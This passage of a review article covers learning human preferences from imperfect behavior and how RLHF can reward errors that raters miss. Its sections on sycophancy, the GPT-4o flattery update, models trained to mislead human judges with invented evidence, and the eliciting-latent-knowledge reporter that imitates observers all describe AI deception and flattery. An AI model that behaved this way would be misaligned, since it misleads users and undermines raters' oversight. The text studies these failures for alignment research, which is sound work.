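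The realistic pair is probably longer, because it also has to specify which choices are mistakes and how serious they are. This part is a conjecture, and the arguments for it are informal. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for chocolate more than how much they will pay for wine, and a full account of human error would have to include many such details. But simplicity fails even without the conjecture. Reversing the signs in both the planner and the reward function leaves the behavior unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program, so a preference for short programs can't distinguish what the customer wants from its exact opposite. (These results assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the right answer happens to be shortest.)

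People do infer what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what counts as sensible behavior, which can't be learned from observation alone. Even a weak assumption, such as that people usually do better than chance, would rule out the anti-rational customer. But it wouldn't be enough to tell the first and last rows of the table apart, because the customer is fairly sensible in both, and a system has to tell them apart to correct a blind spot.

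Asking the customer doesn't avoid the need for assumptions. The complete record of behavior already includes the reply the customer would give, and the system still has to decide whether to trust that reply more than the choice. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's judgments of their own values can change with the order of the questions. Most people would trust the customer's answer if the customer were shown both total bills and asked again, but only because they assume a better-informed choice is a better guide to what someone wants.

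Examining the person's internal reasoning might help more. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and decides to stay in against Bob, who is playing very confidently. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. She makes the same decision in both cases, but through different steps. To use those steps as evidence, however, an observer has to know what each one represents, which is much harder to establish in a human brain than in a short program.

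### Learning the mistakes from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a system that started from a few assumptions could learn people's errors along with their goals. They simulated 12 demonstrators moving around small grids, where some squares carried rewards or penalties. Some demonstrators looked only a few steps ahead or misjudged their chance of slipping onto the wrong square. One gave in to small rewards on the way to larger ones.

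A neural network served as the planner, and every method assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way on all grids. After inferring the rewards, the system planned its own route. The table shows how much of the maximum reward it earned and how well each method predicted the easily tempted demonstrator's moves after the researchers rearranged the walls.

| Further assumption | Reward earned, average of all 12 | Reward earned, tempted demonstrator | Moves predicted, tempted demonstrator |
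|---|---|---|---|
| The demonstrator makes no errors | 67.0% | 86.4% | 60.1% |
| The demonstrator makes only random errors | 79.7% | 74.4% | 59.4% |
| The system knows the rewards on some grids | 89.5% | 91.1% | 58.6% |
| The demonstrator is close to perfect | 86.4% | 87.5% | 61.8% |
| None | 2.6% | 2.6% | 71.1% |

The method without a further assumption predicted the most moves and earned almost nothing. Its planner and reward function fitted the behavior when combined, but the reward function was useless by itself. This is what Christiano's argument and the theorem would lead us to expect. The method that earned the most reward from this demonstrator was also the worst at predicting its moves, although most of the differences in prediction were small. (Several moves are often equally good, so no method could predict them all.)

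Learning the errors therefore worked better on average than assuming the wrong ones, but only with help. In the third row, the help was knowing the rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations, much more than anyone knows about real people's goals. In the fourth, the help was training the network to imitate a perfect planner before it adjusted to the demonstrator.

Neural planners were also imprecise. When the demonstrator made no errors, an exact planner earned 98% of the possible reward, while the learned planners earned about 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the errors. Better planners would reduce the loss but would not remove the need for the assumptions.

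### Mistakes that reveal a goal

If a system knows how someone errs, the errors can make the person's goals easier to infer. A perfectly rational customer chooses plan B whether it saves $1 or $10, so the choice doesn't reveal how much B saves. With β at 0.5, the exponential model predicts that an imperfect customer will choose B 62% of the time when it saves $1 and 99% of the time when it saves $10, so the frequency of mistakes indicates the size of the saving.

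Systematic mistakes can also reveal what people want. Chan and colleagues simulated drivers with four possible sets of preferences, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead all merged between two other cars in much the same way. Among drivers who planned only three steps ahead, those who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake, while the others merged. Identifying one of four sets of preferences takes 2 bits of information. The shortsighted drivers' behavior provided about 1 bit, and the farsighted drivers' behavior provided less than 0.01.

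In this test, Chan and colleagues gave the system the correct model of the drivers' mistakes. In other simulations, knowing the right type of mistake but not its strength was often still much better than assuming random errors. They used simulated people because checking the method on real people would require knowing what those people really wanted, and researchers could only learn this from behavior or statements that might contain mistakes. This difficulty also limits what the result shows about real people.

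### Centaur

Researchers can now predict human choices much better than the exponential formula does. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) further trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, on written records of 160 psychology experiments. The records contain more than 10 million choices by 60,092 people. They scored the model during this training only on how well it predicted the participants' responses, so Centaur is a large-scale example of imitation.

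Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than models that psychologists had designed for the individual experiments. Its average loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice) was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for those models. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 64% and 57%. Centaur also predicted choices better than a specialized model when the researchers changed an experiment's story or added a third option.

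One of the tests shows that a model can match human judgment without being accurate. In an earlier study, participants predicted other people's moves in simple economic games much better than they predicted an artificial agent's. Centaur was right about people 64% of the time and about the agent 35% of the time. Binz and colleagues count this as a success because Centaur had the same weakness as the participants. A system meant to help someone win such a game, however, should predict both well.

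Critics doubt that Centaur reveals much about how people think. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step toward a model of behavior without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether reproducing people's answers shows that a model reaches them in a human way. O'Grady (2025) reports in a *Science* news article that Centaur can recall more digits than people typically can and respond faster than any person. Many human mistakes come from limited memory and time, so a model without those limits may predict the mistakes in familiar experiments but miss them elsewhere.

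Centaur can also predict choices without knowing what the participants were trying to do. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested it on four experiments after removing the instructions or replacing them with an order to always press J. It still predicted people's choices better than the specialized models in all four. When they removed everything except the sequence of choices, it still outperformed those models in two of the four. Liu and Ding suggest that Centaur uses patterns such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their responses.

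The false instruction was a slightly unfair test, because the earlier choices in the record showed that the participant was not following it. Centaur also predicted better with the real instructions, so it does use them to some extent. But whether a choice is a mistake depends on the task, so a model that predicts key presses only from previous key presses cannot identify which ones were wrong.

### Expecting people to be too rational

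General language models can make the opposite error and predict too few mistakes. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested how well several models predicted people's choices in 9,831 pairs of gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. When GPT-4o reasoned before answering, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with choosing the gamble of higher expected value, which is the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. People's real choices had a correlation of only 0.48. GPT-4o's predictions came closer to people's real choices when the researchers asked it to predict what monkeys would choose.

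The researchers also tested whether the models could infer preferences from choices. The models saw 47 decisions, such as someone taking one candy instead of two others, and judged how strongly each suggested a liking for a particular candy. GPT-4o's ranking closely matched people's, with a correlation of 0.97, but people made these inferences as if the person choosing were almost perfectly rational. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models match how people expect others to act rather than how people really act.

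A system that interprets behavior in this way may therefore misjudge people's mistakes as people themselves do. It would tend to assume, as another person might, that the customer had read the fees. The models in this study date from 2024, so the numbers may not hold for current ones. Bini and Jin (2026) tested a range of models on economic and financial decisions. Larger or more advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, while the advanced large models often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs. But the tests covered the models' own decisions, so they don't show what the models expect of people.

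### Predicting an error and recognizing it

A system that wants to improve on a choice needs two answers: what the person will do, and what the person would do without the mistake. Centaur was trained to give only the first. (A model can similarly report what a person would believe instead of what is true.)

Mistakes are easiest to identify when there is an agreed standard. If someone misjudges a probability, a calculation can show the error. Mistakes are harder to identify when a choice depends on preferences. A person who takes a certain $5 over a 60% chance of $10 gives up $1 of expected value, but they may dislike risk. Calling the choice either a mistake or a preference requires an assumption about what they care about.

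Some assumptions are safe enough to use. The study of heart attack tests could treat certain decisions as errors because records showed who later died and nobody doubts that doctors want their patients to live. A city plan affects many things that people value differently, so no assumption about what its designers should have done is as safe.

Developers can also give a system a list of human errors that psychologists have described, such as the planning fallacy, and have it correct for them. This should help with the listed errors, but if nobody has noticed an error, the system will treat its effects as something people want.

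## Models trained on ratings by people who miss errors

Chatbot developers ask people which of two answers is better and train the chatbot to give the kind of answer people prefer. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), can produce a model that writes better answers than its raters could, because people often recognize a good answer they couldn't have written. Developers mostly don't try to model people's mistakes, but raters can reward errors they don't notice.

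### How a missed error earns a reward

RLHF has three steps. First, raters compare pairs of answers to the same question. Developers then train a reward model, which gives every answer a score *r*, so that the scores predict the raters' choices:

P(raters prefer B to A) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

This is the exponential choice model with two options and β set to 1. Finally, developers train the chatbot to earn high scores without moving too far from its original behavior. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze the ideal result of this last step, which has the same form as the formula for game programs that stay close to human play:

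new probability ∝ old probability × exp(*r* / λ)

The smaller λ is, the harder training pushes toward high scores.

Suppose a user asks for a program that counts the days between two dates. Answer A is correct but clumsy. Answer B is short and clearly explained, but it gives wrong results in leap years. Of 100 raters, 20 try a leap year and choose A. Of the other 80, 70 choose B because it is easier to read. B wins 70% of the comparisons, so its score is higher than A's by ln(0.7 / 0.3), or 0.85. The first row of the table shows what happens to a chatbot that originally gave answer B 20% of the time. In the second row, 60 raters notice the error and 35 of the other 40 choose B.

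| Raters who notice the error | Comparisons that B wins | B after training, λ = 1 | B after training, λ = 0.5 | B after training, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 37% | 58% | 95% |
| 60% | 35% | 12% | 7% | 1% |

The raters' blind spot enters in the first step, and the later steps can't remove it. The reward model in the first row already predicts the raters' choices perfectly. More raters of the same kind wouldn't help, because the answer chosen more than half the time wins. In this example, B loses only if more than 43% of raters notice the error. Random clicks by careless raters would only bring the two scores closer together.

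Shapira and colleagues prove that training makes a fault more common exactly when the average of exp(*r* / λ) is higher for answers with the fault than for answers without it, where *r* is the reward model's score and a lower λ means more intense training. This average depends heavily on the highest scores. Suppose every answer that corrects a user's false belief scores 1. Of the answers that agree with the user, 95% score 0, and the other 5% are so persuasive that they score 3. The corrections have a much higher average score, and at λ = 1 training favors them. At λ = 0.5 training favors agreement, because the few persuasive answers raise the average of exp(*r* / λ) so much. A reward model can therefore score typical answers correctly and still make a fault more common when training is intense.

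### Rewards for agreeing with the user

The best-studied error of this kind is sycophancy, agreeing with or flattering users when they need a correction. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found it in all five chatbots tested. When a user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

To check whether raters were partly responsible, the researchers had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers by 23 features, then fitted a statistical model to the raters' choices. No single feature changed the chance that raters would prefer an answer by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most influential features, but raters also favored truthful answers.

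In a harder test, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and had a chatbot write convincing defenses of them, keeping the best of 4,096 attempts at each. The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred the defense to a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained why the user was wrong, but for the hardest misconceptions it still chose the defense 45% of the time. Crowdworkers generally preferred the explained corrections too, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They probably couldn't tell which argument was sound, since the researchers didn't let them look anything up. A wish for flattery can't explain their errors, because they were judging someone else's belief.

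Newer evidence suggests that raters' general preference for agreement is weak. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with users is often appropriate because users are often right. They counted how often the preferred answer in three large collections of ratings was more agreeable than the rejected one, and subtracted how often it was less agreeable. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare chatbots, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries.

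The collections differed most where agreeing with the user was wrong. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters slightly favored correction. Developers can therefore reduce this error by changing who rates the answers and what raters are asked to consider. However, an AI grader decided which claims were valid. It matched human labels on about 92% of test cases, so it would probably miss a false belief that the researchers held.

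Even a weak preference can do harm if developers give it more weight. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update did well in the company's standard tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it, then began withdrawing it a few days later.

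In June 2026, Anthropic reported that sycophancy was "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, although overly discouraging replies had become slightly more common. Sycophancy remains more common on some topics than others. In an Anthropic study quoted by Willison (2026), an automatic classifier found it in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a profile of the user before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

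### More approval without more accuracy

People also tend to approve flawed answers that are assertive or long, according to earlier studies cited in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). Wen and colleagues tested whether training leads models to exploit these weaknesses. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge the chosen answer. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it and write their own tests.

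For the stories, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and one on general chatbot ratings. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before and after training |
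|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, general chatbot ratings | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training hardly changed the models' accuracy, but afterward they defended wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. Their programs became harder to read, and some incorrect ones passed every test the students wrote.

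The story results have a serious flaw, which Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll describe in a 2026 post on the ICLR conference blog, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The reward models weren't given the stories, so they could only score arguments on whether they sounded good. The models being trained were given extracts so short that 86% to 88% of them lacked the information needed to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model that reasoned before answering, training on general chatbot ratings raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

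They corrected only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the tests with human raters. The programming task had a milder version of the flaw, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short. The original figures therefore probably overstate how much ordinary RLHF misleads people, but they do show what training can produce when being persuasive is much easier than being right.

### Knowing the truth and reporting it

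Wen and colleagues' story model usually lacked the information it needed to find the right answer. The problem may be harder to fix when a model has information that its raters can't see. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, meaning knowledge that a model uses internally but doesn't report.

In one example, an AI system runs a vault that protects a diamond. Part of the system, the predictor, works out what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. People watch the predicted video and approve the actions if the diamond is still there at the end. But a thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor may have to represent the theft and the picture, but people watching the video would see nothing wrong.

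Developers could train another model, the reporter, to answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" from the predictor's representation. They want true answers, but they might get a reporter that gives the answer a person watching the video would believe.

| What happened | Label from people watching | Truthful reporter | Reporter that imitates the observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stayed in place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
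| A thief took it in view of the camera | No | No | No |
| A thief took it and left a picture | Yes | No | Yes |

If the training data contains only the first two cases, both reporters fit it perfectly. If it also contains the third, with the label people would give, the imitating reporter fits better. More labels from the same observers would therefore make the problem worse.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered several remedies, and tested each by looking for a hypothetical case in which it would fail. One was to penalize complicated reporters, since imitating a person ought to take a longer program than reading off a fact. But if the predictor represents the world very differently from people, translating its representation into human terms could take an even longer program. Another was to penalize slow reporters, which fails if the translation needs more computation than the imitation.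 LessWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes the problem as still open. *When Your AIs Deceive You* proves a related result about raters who see only part of what happens, and identifies deception as one of two ways RLHF can fail in that case.

Researchers have tested some methods on real models, including probes, which are small classifiers that look for signs of a false answer in a model's representations. Wen and colleagues adapted a probe that had detected bad programs from a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly (AUC 0.993), but it did little better than guessing on their own RLHF-trained models. This is weaker evidence against probes than it seems, because a probe can't detect an error that the model doesn't represent.

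### Strong students of weak supervisors

Another way to study the problem is to replace the human rater with a small model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small model on correct answers, used it to label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They also trained the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do. They then calculated how much of the gap the student had closed:

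performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (student trained on correct answers − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70%, and a student trained on correct answers 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

The students nearly always beat their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its labels came from a model at the level of GPT-2, which OpenAI had released four years earlier. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% when the supervisor was only slightly weaker, but almost nothing when it was much weaker. They did worst on the task closest to RLHF, which was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, as a reward model does. There they usually recovered only about 10%.

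The students also copied some of their supervisors' errors. A student that was always right would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right, but the students often agreed more than that. In the language tasks, the students learned the supervisor's mistakes later in training, so stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap. Finding that moment requires the correct answers, though. Larger students copied fewer errors, even though they had more capacity to learn them.

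Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by training the student partly on its own answers:

(1 − α) × (loss against the supervisor's label) + α × (loss against the student's own most likely answer)

The second part of the loss lets the student keep its own answer when it is confident that a label is wrong. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. But it can help only if the student's own answer is better than the label. If the student has learned a popular misconception from human texts, the loss will make it more certain of that misconception.

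Human errors may also be easier to copy than a small model's. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably have a clear internal representation of how people behave, while GPT-4 may have had no such representation of a weaker model's mistakes. A student trained on human labels could then learn to predict the rater, just as the reporter learns to predict the observer. The experiments may also have been too easy because GPT-4 had already read many texts by people who could do these tasks well. No such texts will exist for abilities that people lack.

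### Which errors the student inherits

Later theory has concentrated on the errors that a student can't or doesn't copy. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) summarizes work in which the student beats its supervisor because it is unable to fit the supervisor's mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives a bound from this line of research:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (misfit − ε)

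The misfit measures how far the student's answers are from the supervisor's labels. If the supervisor's error is 0.30, the misfit is 0.12 and ε is 0.02, the student's error is at most 0.20. A student that reproduces every label has a misfit of zero, so the bound guarantees no improvement. Disagreement alone doesn't guarantee improvement either. These proofs often assume that the student can represent the correct answers, and the guaranteed gain disappears when ε is as large as the misfit.

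A supervisor's accuracy doesn't determine how useful it is. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) shows that some of a supervisor's errors pass to the student while others get filtered out, so the best supervisor for one student may not be the best for another. Sycophancy is probably among the errors that pass easily. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains that a model tends to learn a simple bad habit that accounts for a lot of the feedback. Agreeing with the user is much simpler to learn than judging when the user is right.

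Recent experiments have closed more of the gap. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a filter that predicts which of the supervisor's labels are correct, so that the student can learn only from those. On general knowledge, mathematics and chess, students trained with the filter did about as well as those trained on correct answers. But the filter relies on the supervisor's internal representations, which developers can't read in a human rater.

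*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tested reward models on kinds of preferences that were missing from their training data. Models given ordinary weak-to-strong training scored 6.37 percentage points below models trained on correct labels for the new preferences. Only 1.15 points of this gap came from using weak labels, and a better method reduced that portion to 0.23. The other 5.22 points came from the change in preferences and would have remained even if the labels for the original preferences had been perfect. Correcting raters' errors in one area may therefore do little to improve a model's judgment in another.

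### Errors in the answer key

Experts with plenty of time also miss errors. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from physicists, each with a definite answer that a leading expert could work out in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the physicists who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. Astra's answer matched the corrected solution each time.

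If a developer had used the original answers as training targets, the model would have lost reward for correct answers. The researchers found the errors because they investigated disagreements and because a physicist can recheck a calculation independently of the model. The same procedure would miss an error that the expert and the model had both made, since their answers would match.

### Giving raters help

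Better tools could help raters catch more errors. An AI critic could point out possible errors, two models could argue for opposite answers, or a rater could run a program instead of reading it. In the leap-year example, a critic that mentions the problem might raise the share of raters who notice it from 20% to 60%. The reward would then favor the correct program, and harder training would make the error rarer. A checklist similarly helped radiologists notice the breast mass on a chest scan.

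Debate between models has helped people judge answers in at least one demanding test. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had two models argue for different answers about a story that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. The judges could also see which quotations came from the story, which would protect them from the invented evidence that Wen and colleagues' models used.

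Tools don't always work so well. The students in Wen and colleagues' experiment could run the programs they were checking. When the programs came from the model after RLHF, the students spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests, yet made more mistakes. They chose the tests themselves, so a program could fail in cases they didn't think to try. Wen and colleagues also note that researchers tested critiques on subtle, misleading errors in 2022, but that most work on aids for raters didn't include such a test.

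Developers can also correct the reward directly. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes giving the model a description of its evaluator during training, then a description of an ideal evaluator when people use the model. Both methods, like correcting for a list of known human errors, require someone to have noticed the fault.

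An AI assistant may find an error that nobody has noticed, provided it doesn't share the rater's habits. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested what happens when an AI judge replaces the rater. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, to satisfy judges whose instructions emphasized values such as empathy and supportiveness. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the instructions played those values down. The researchers chose values likely to cause this, so the result shows a possible problem, not a typical one. A critic trained on the same raters' preferences could have a similar weakness, and might praise the tidy program without testing it on a leap year.

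## When people and models make different mistakes

An AI critic helps a rater most when it makes different mistakes from the rater. Suppose a radiologist and a model each judge whether 100 scans show a nodule, and each judges 80 correctly. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on 4 scans (20% of 20%). If their error consistency is 0.5, they will agree on 84 scans instead of the 68 expected by chance. Of the 16 scans they disagree on, the radiologist will be wrong on 8 and the model on the other 8. Since each misjudges 20 scans in total, both will be wrong on the same 12.

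The last three columns of the table show how many scans the pair gets right if it settles a quarter, half or three quarters of its disagreements correctly.

| Error consistency | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong | Quarter settled correctly | Half settled correctly | Three quarters settled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 32 | 4 | 72 | 80 | 88 |
| 0.5 | 72 | 16 | 12 | 76 | 80 | 84 |
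| 1 | 80 | 0 | 20 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

When a radiologist and a model make different errors, working together improves accuracy only if they settle their disagreements better than chance. If they toss a coin, they get 80 scans right on average, the same as either alone. If the radiologist is usually wrong when overruling the model, they get fewer than 80 right.

Complementarity means that a person and a model do better together than either does alone. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) gives two conditions for it. The person and the model must make different errors, and each must be more accurate when more confident, so that confidence can indicate which one to believe.

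### How large an accuracy gap a pair can tolerate

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, worked out how accuracy and overlap together determine what a pair can achieve. In their model, each member gives every possible label a score. Let *d* be the gap between the average score of the right label and that of the wrong ones, divided by the random spread of the scores. A higher *d* means a more accurate member. Let ρ be the correlation between the two members' scores for the same label, apart from what the right answer explains. For a person with *d*ₚ and a model with *d*ₘ, the best possible combination acts like a single judge with strength *r*, where

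*r*² = (*d*ₚ² + *d*ₘ² − 2ρ*d*ₚ*d*ₘ) / (1 − ρ²).

For two equally good members, this simplifies to 2*d*² / (1 + ρ), so a higher correlation always makes such a pair weaker. The table applies the formula to a task with 16 labels in which each member alone is right 80% of the time. The correlations are close to those Steyvers and colleagues estimated from real answers.

| Pair | Correlation | Accuracy of the best combination |
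|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.62 | 86% |
| Two models | 0.71 | 85% |
| A person and a model | 0.33 | 91% |

Steyvers and colleagues count a mixed pair as complementary only if it beats both a pair of people and a pair of models. This requires

*r*² > 2*d*ₚ² / (1 + ρₚₚ) and *r*² > 2*d*ₘ² / (1 + ρₘₘ),

where ρₚₚ is the correlation between two people and ρₘₘ the correlation between two models. With the correlations in the table and a person who is right 80% of the time, the model's accuracy has to be between about 63% and 96%. A less accurate model is worth less than a second person, and a more accurate one would do better with a second model as its partner. If the person's and the model's scores were completely uncorrelated, the lower limit would fall to about 35% and the upper limit would be close to 100%.

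The same formula also shows when a pair beats each of its members. If the person is the stronger member, the gain over the person alone is

*r*² − *d*ₚ² = (*d*ₘ − ρ*d*ₚ)² / (1 − ρ²),

which is never negative. An ideal combination therefore can't do worse than its better member, but it may gain nothing. With a correlation of 0.7, a model whose *d* is 70% of the person's is useless as a partner.

In the study, 145 people and five image networks sorted photographs distorted by noise into 16 categories. At the lowest noise level, the correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. Confidence mattered a lot when combining their answers. At the highest noise level, pairs of one person and one network were right 74.8% of the time when the method used both members' confidence and corrected for their typical errors on each category,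 and 63.6% of the time when it did neither.

The five networks are old designs, so current models' mistakes may overlap with people's more or less than these did. But the formula shows that a more human-like model can be a less useful partner. If training raised the correlation between the person and the model from 0.33 to 0.62 without changing their accuracy, the pair in the table would be right 86% of the time, no more often than two people. Steyvers and colleagues point out that reducing this correlation is the opposite of what researchers want when they build models of human vision.

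### Training a model for its partner's weak cases

Developers can aim for different errors directly. In learning to defer, which David Madras and colleagues introduced under that name in 2018, a system learns both to answer cases and to decide which ones to pass to a person. If *s* is the probability that it passes a case on, training reduces the average of

(1 − *s*) × (model's loss) + *s* × (person's loss).

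Where the person is reliable, the system can reduce this loss by raising *s*. The model's own loss on those cases then hardly counts, so training concentrates on the cases where the person is less reliable. An ordinary system hands over a case whenever it is unsure, without considering how reliable the person is, so it may hand the case to someone even less likely to get it right.

Suppose half of a clinic's scans are routine and half are unusual, and a small model can't be excellent at both.

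| | Routine scans | Unusual scans | All scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 95% | 60% | 77.5% |
| Model trained to work alone | 90% | 80% | 85% |
| Model trained for this radiologist | 60% | 88% | 74% |

If the radiologist reads the routine scans and the model reads the unusual ones, the team's accuracy is 87.5% with the first model and 91.5% with the second. The second model is less accurate on its own, so a developer who compared only the two models' individual scores would reject it.

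This method needs the person's answers and the correct answers for the same cases. If the "correct" answers are radiologists' opinions, an error that most radiologists make will be scored as correct. On the gorilla scan, most radiologists' reports would match a label taken from other radiologists, so the person's loss would usually be zero and the system would learn to pass such scans to a person. For a disease that radiologists tend to miss, a label based on an outcome, such as a biopsy result, would raise the person's loss, and the system would learn to pass fewer of those scans to a person.

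Learning to defer also assumes that the system decides who handles each case, but judges and doctors usually see the model's advice and then make the decision themselves.

### What happens when people make the final decision

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected experiments that measured the performance of a person alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. The 74 papers they selected from 5,126 were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and contained 106 experiments with 370 results. They converted each result to Hedges' *g*, the difference in average performance divided by its standard deviation.

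| Comparison | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, when the person was better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, when the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The pair's large gain over the person alone is weaker evidence for teamwork than it seems. As *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* explains, anyone paired with a more accurate system can improve by always following its advice. A stricter test compares the pair with whichever of the two does better alone. On average, the pair did worse on that test, so an organization that cared only about the measured result would have done better to use just the person or just the system.

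The ideal combination in Steyvers and colleagues' formula is never less accurate than its better member, so these losses probably came from how people used the advice. One experiment in the collection used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's advice. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with advice. If the errors had been unrelated, the person, the AI or both would have been right on 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. Both tasks left room to do better than either the AI or people alone, but only the people who knew about birds did so.

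Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. This is a hypothesis, because nobody assigned the accuracy gap at random, and tasks that suit AI may also differ from other tasks in other ways. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. Calibrated confidence may still help when a formula combines the answers, as it did in Steyvers and colleagues' work, even if people use it poorly.

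Results also depended on the type of task. Teams did worse than their better member when choosing between fixed options (*g* = −0.27). When they created something, such as a text or a picture, the average was positive (0.19), but the interval included zero. In more than 95% of the systems the person made the final decision, and only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. The collection therefore provides little evidence about learning to defer, and none about AI systems released after mid-2023.

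People may also give advice too much weight when it rests on evidence they have already seen. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this error, called correlation neglect. Suppose a doctor starts with even odds that a patient has pneumonia, then sees a shadow on the X-ray and becomes 80% sure, which is odds of 4 to 1. A model reads the same X-ray and is also 80% sure. If the doctor treats the two opinions as independent, the odds become 16 to 1, or 94%. But if the model relied on the same shadow, its opinion adds no new evidence, and the doctor should still be 80% sure. A human-like model is more likely to rely on the same evidence as the person it advises, so its agreement is more likely to make that person overconfident.

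### Medical diagnosis

Combining answers by a rule avoids some of these problems. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses that people and AI models gave for over 2,100 written cases. Groups containing both were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models, and adding one model to a group of people, or one person to a group of models, noticeably improved the result. The researchers attribute this to people and models making systematically different errors, which cancel out. Such a study can show that the answers contain complementary information, but not that doctors in a clinic would use it well, because nobody had to decide whether to change their mind.

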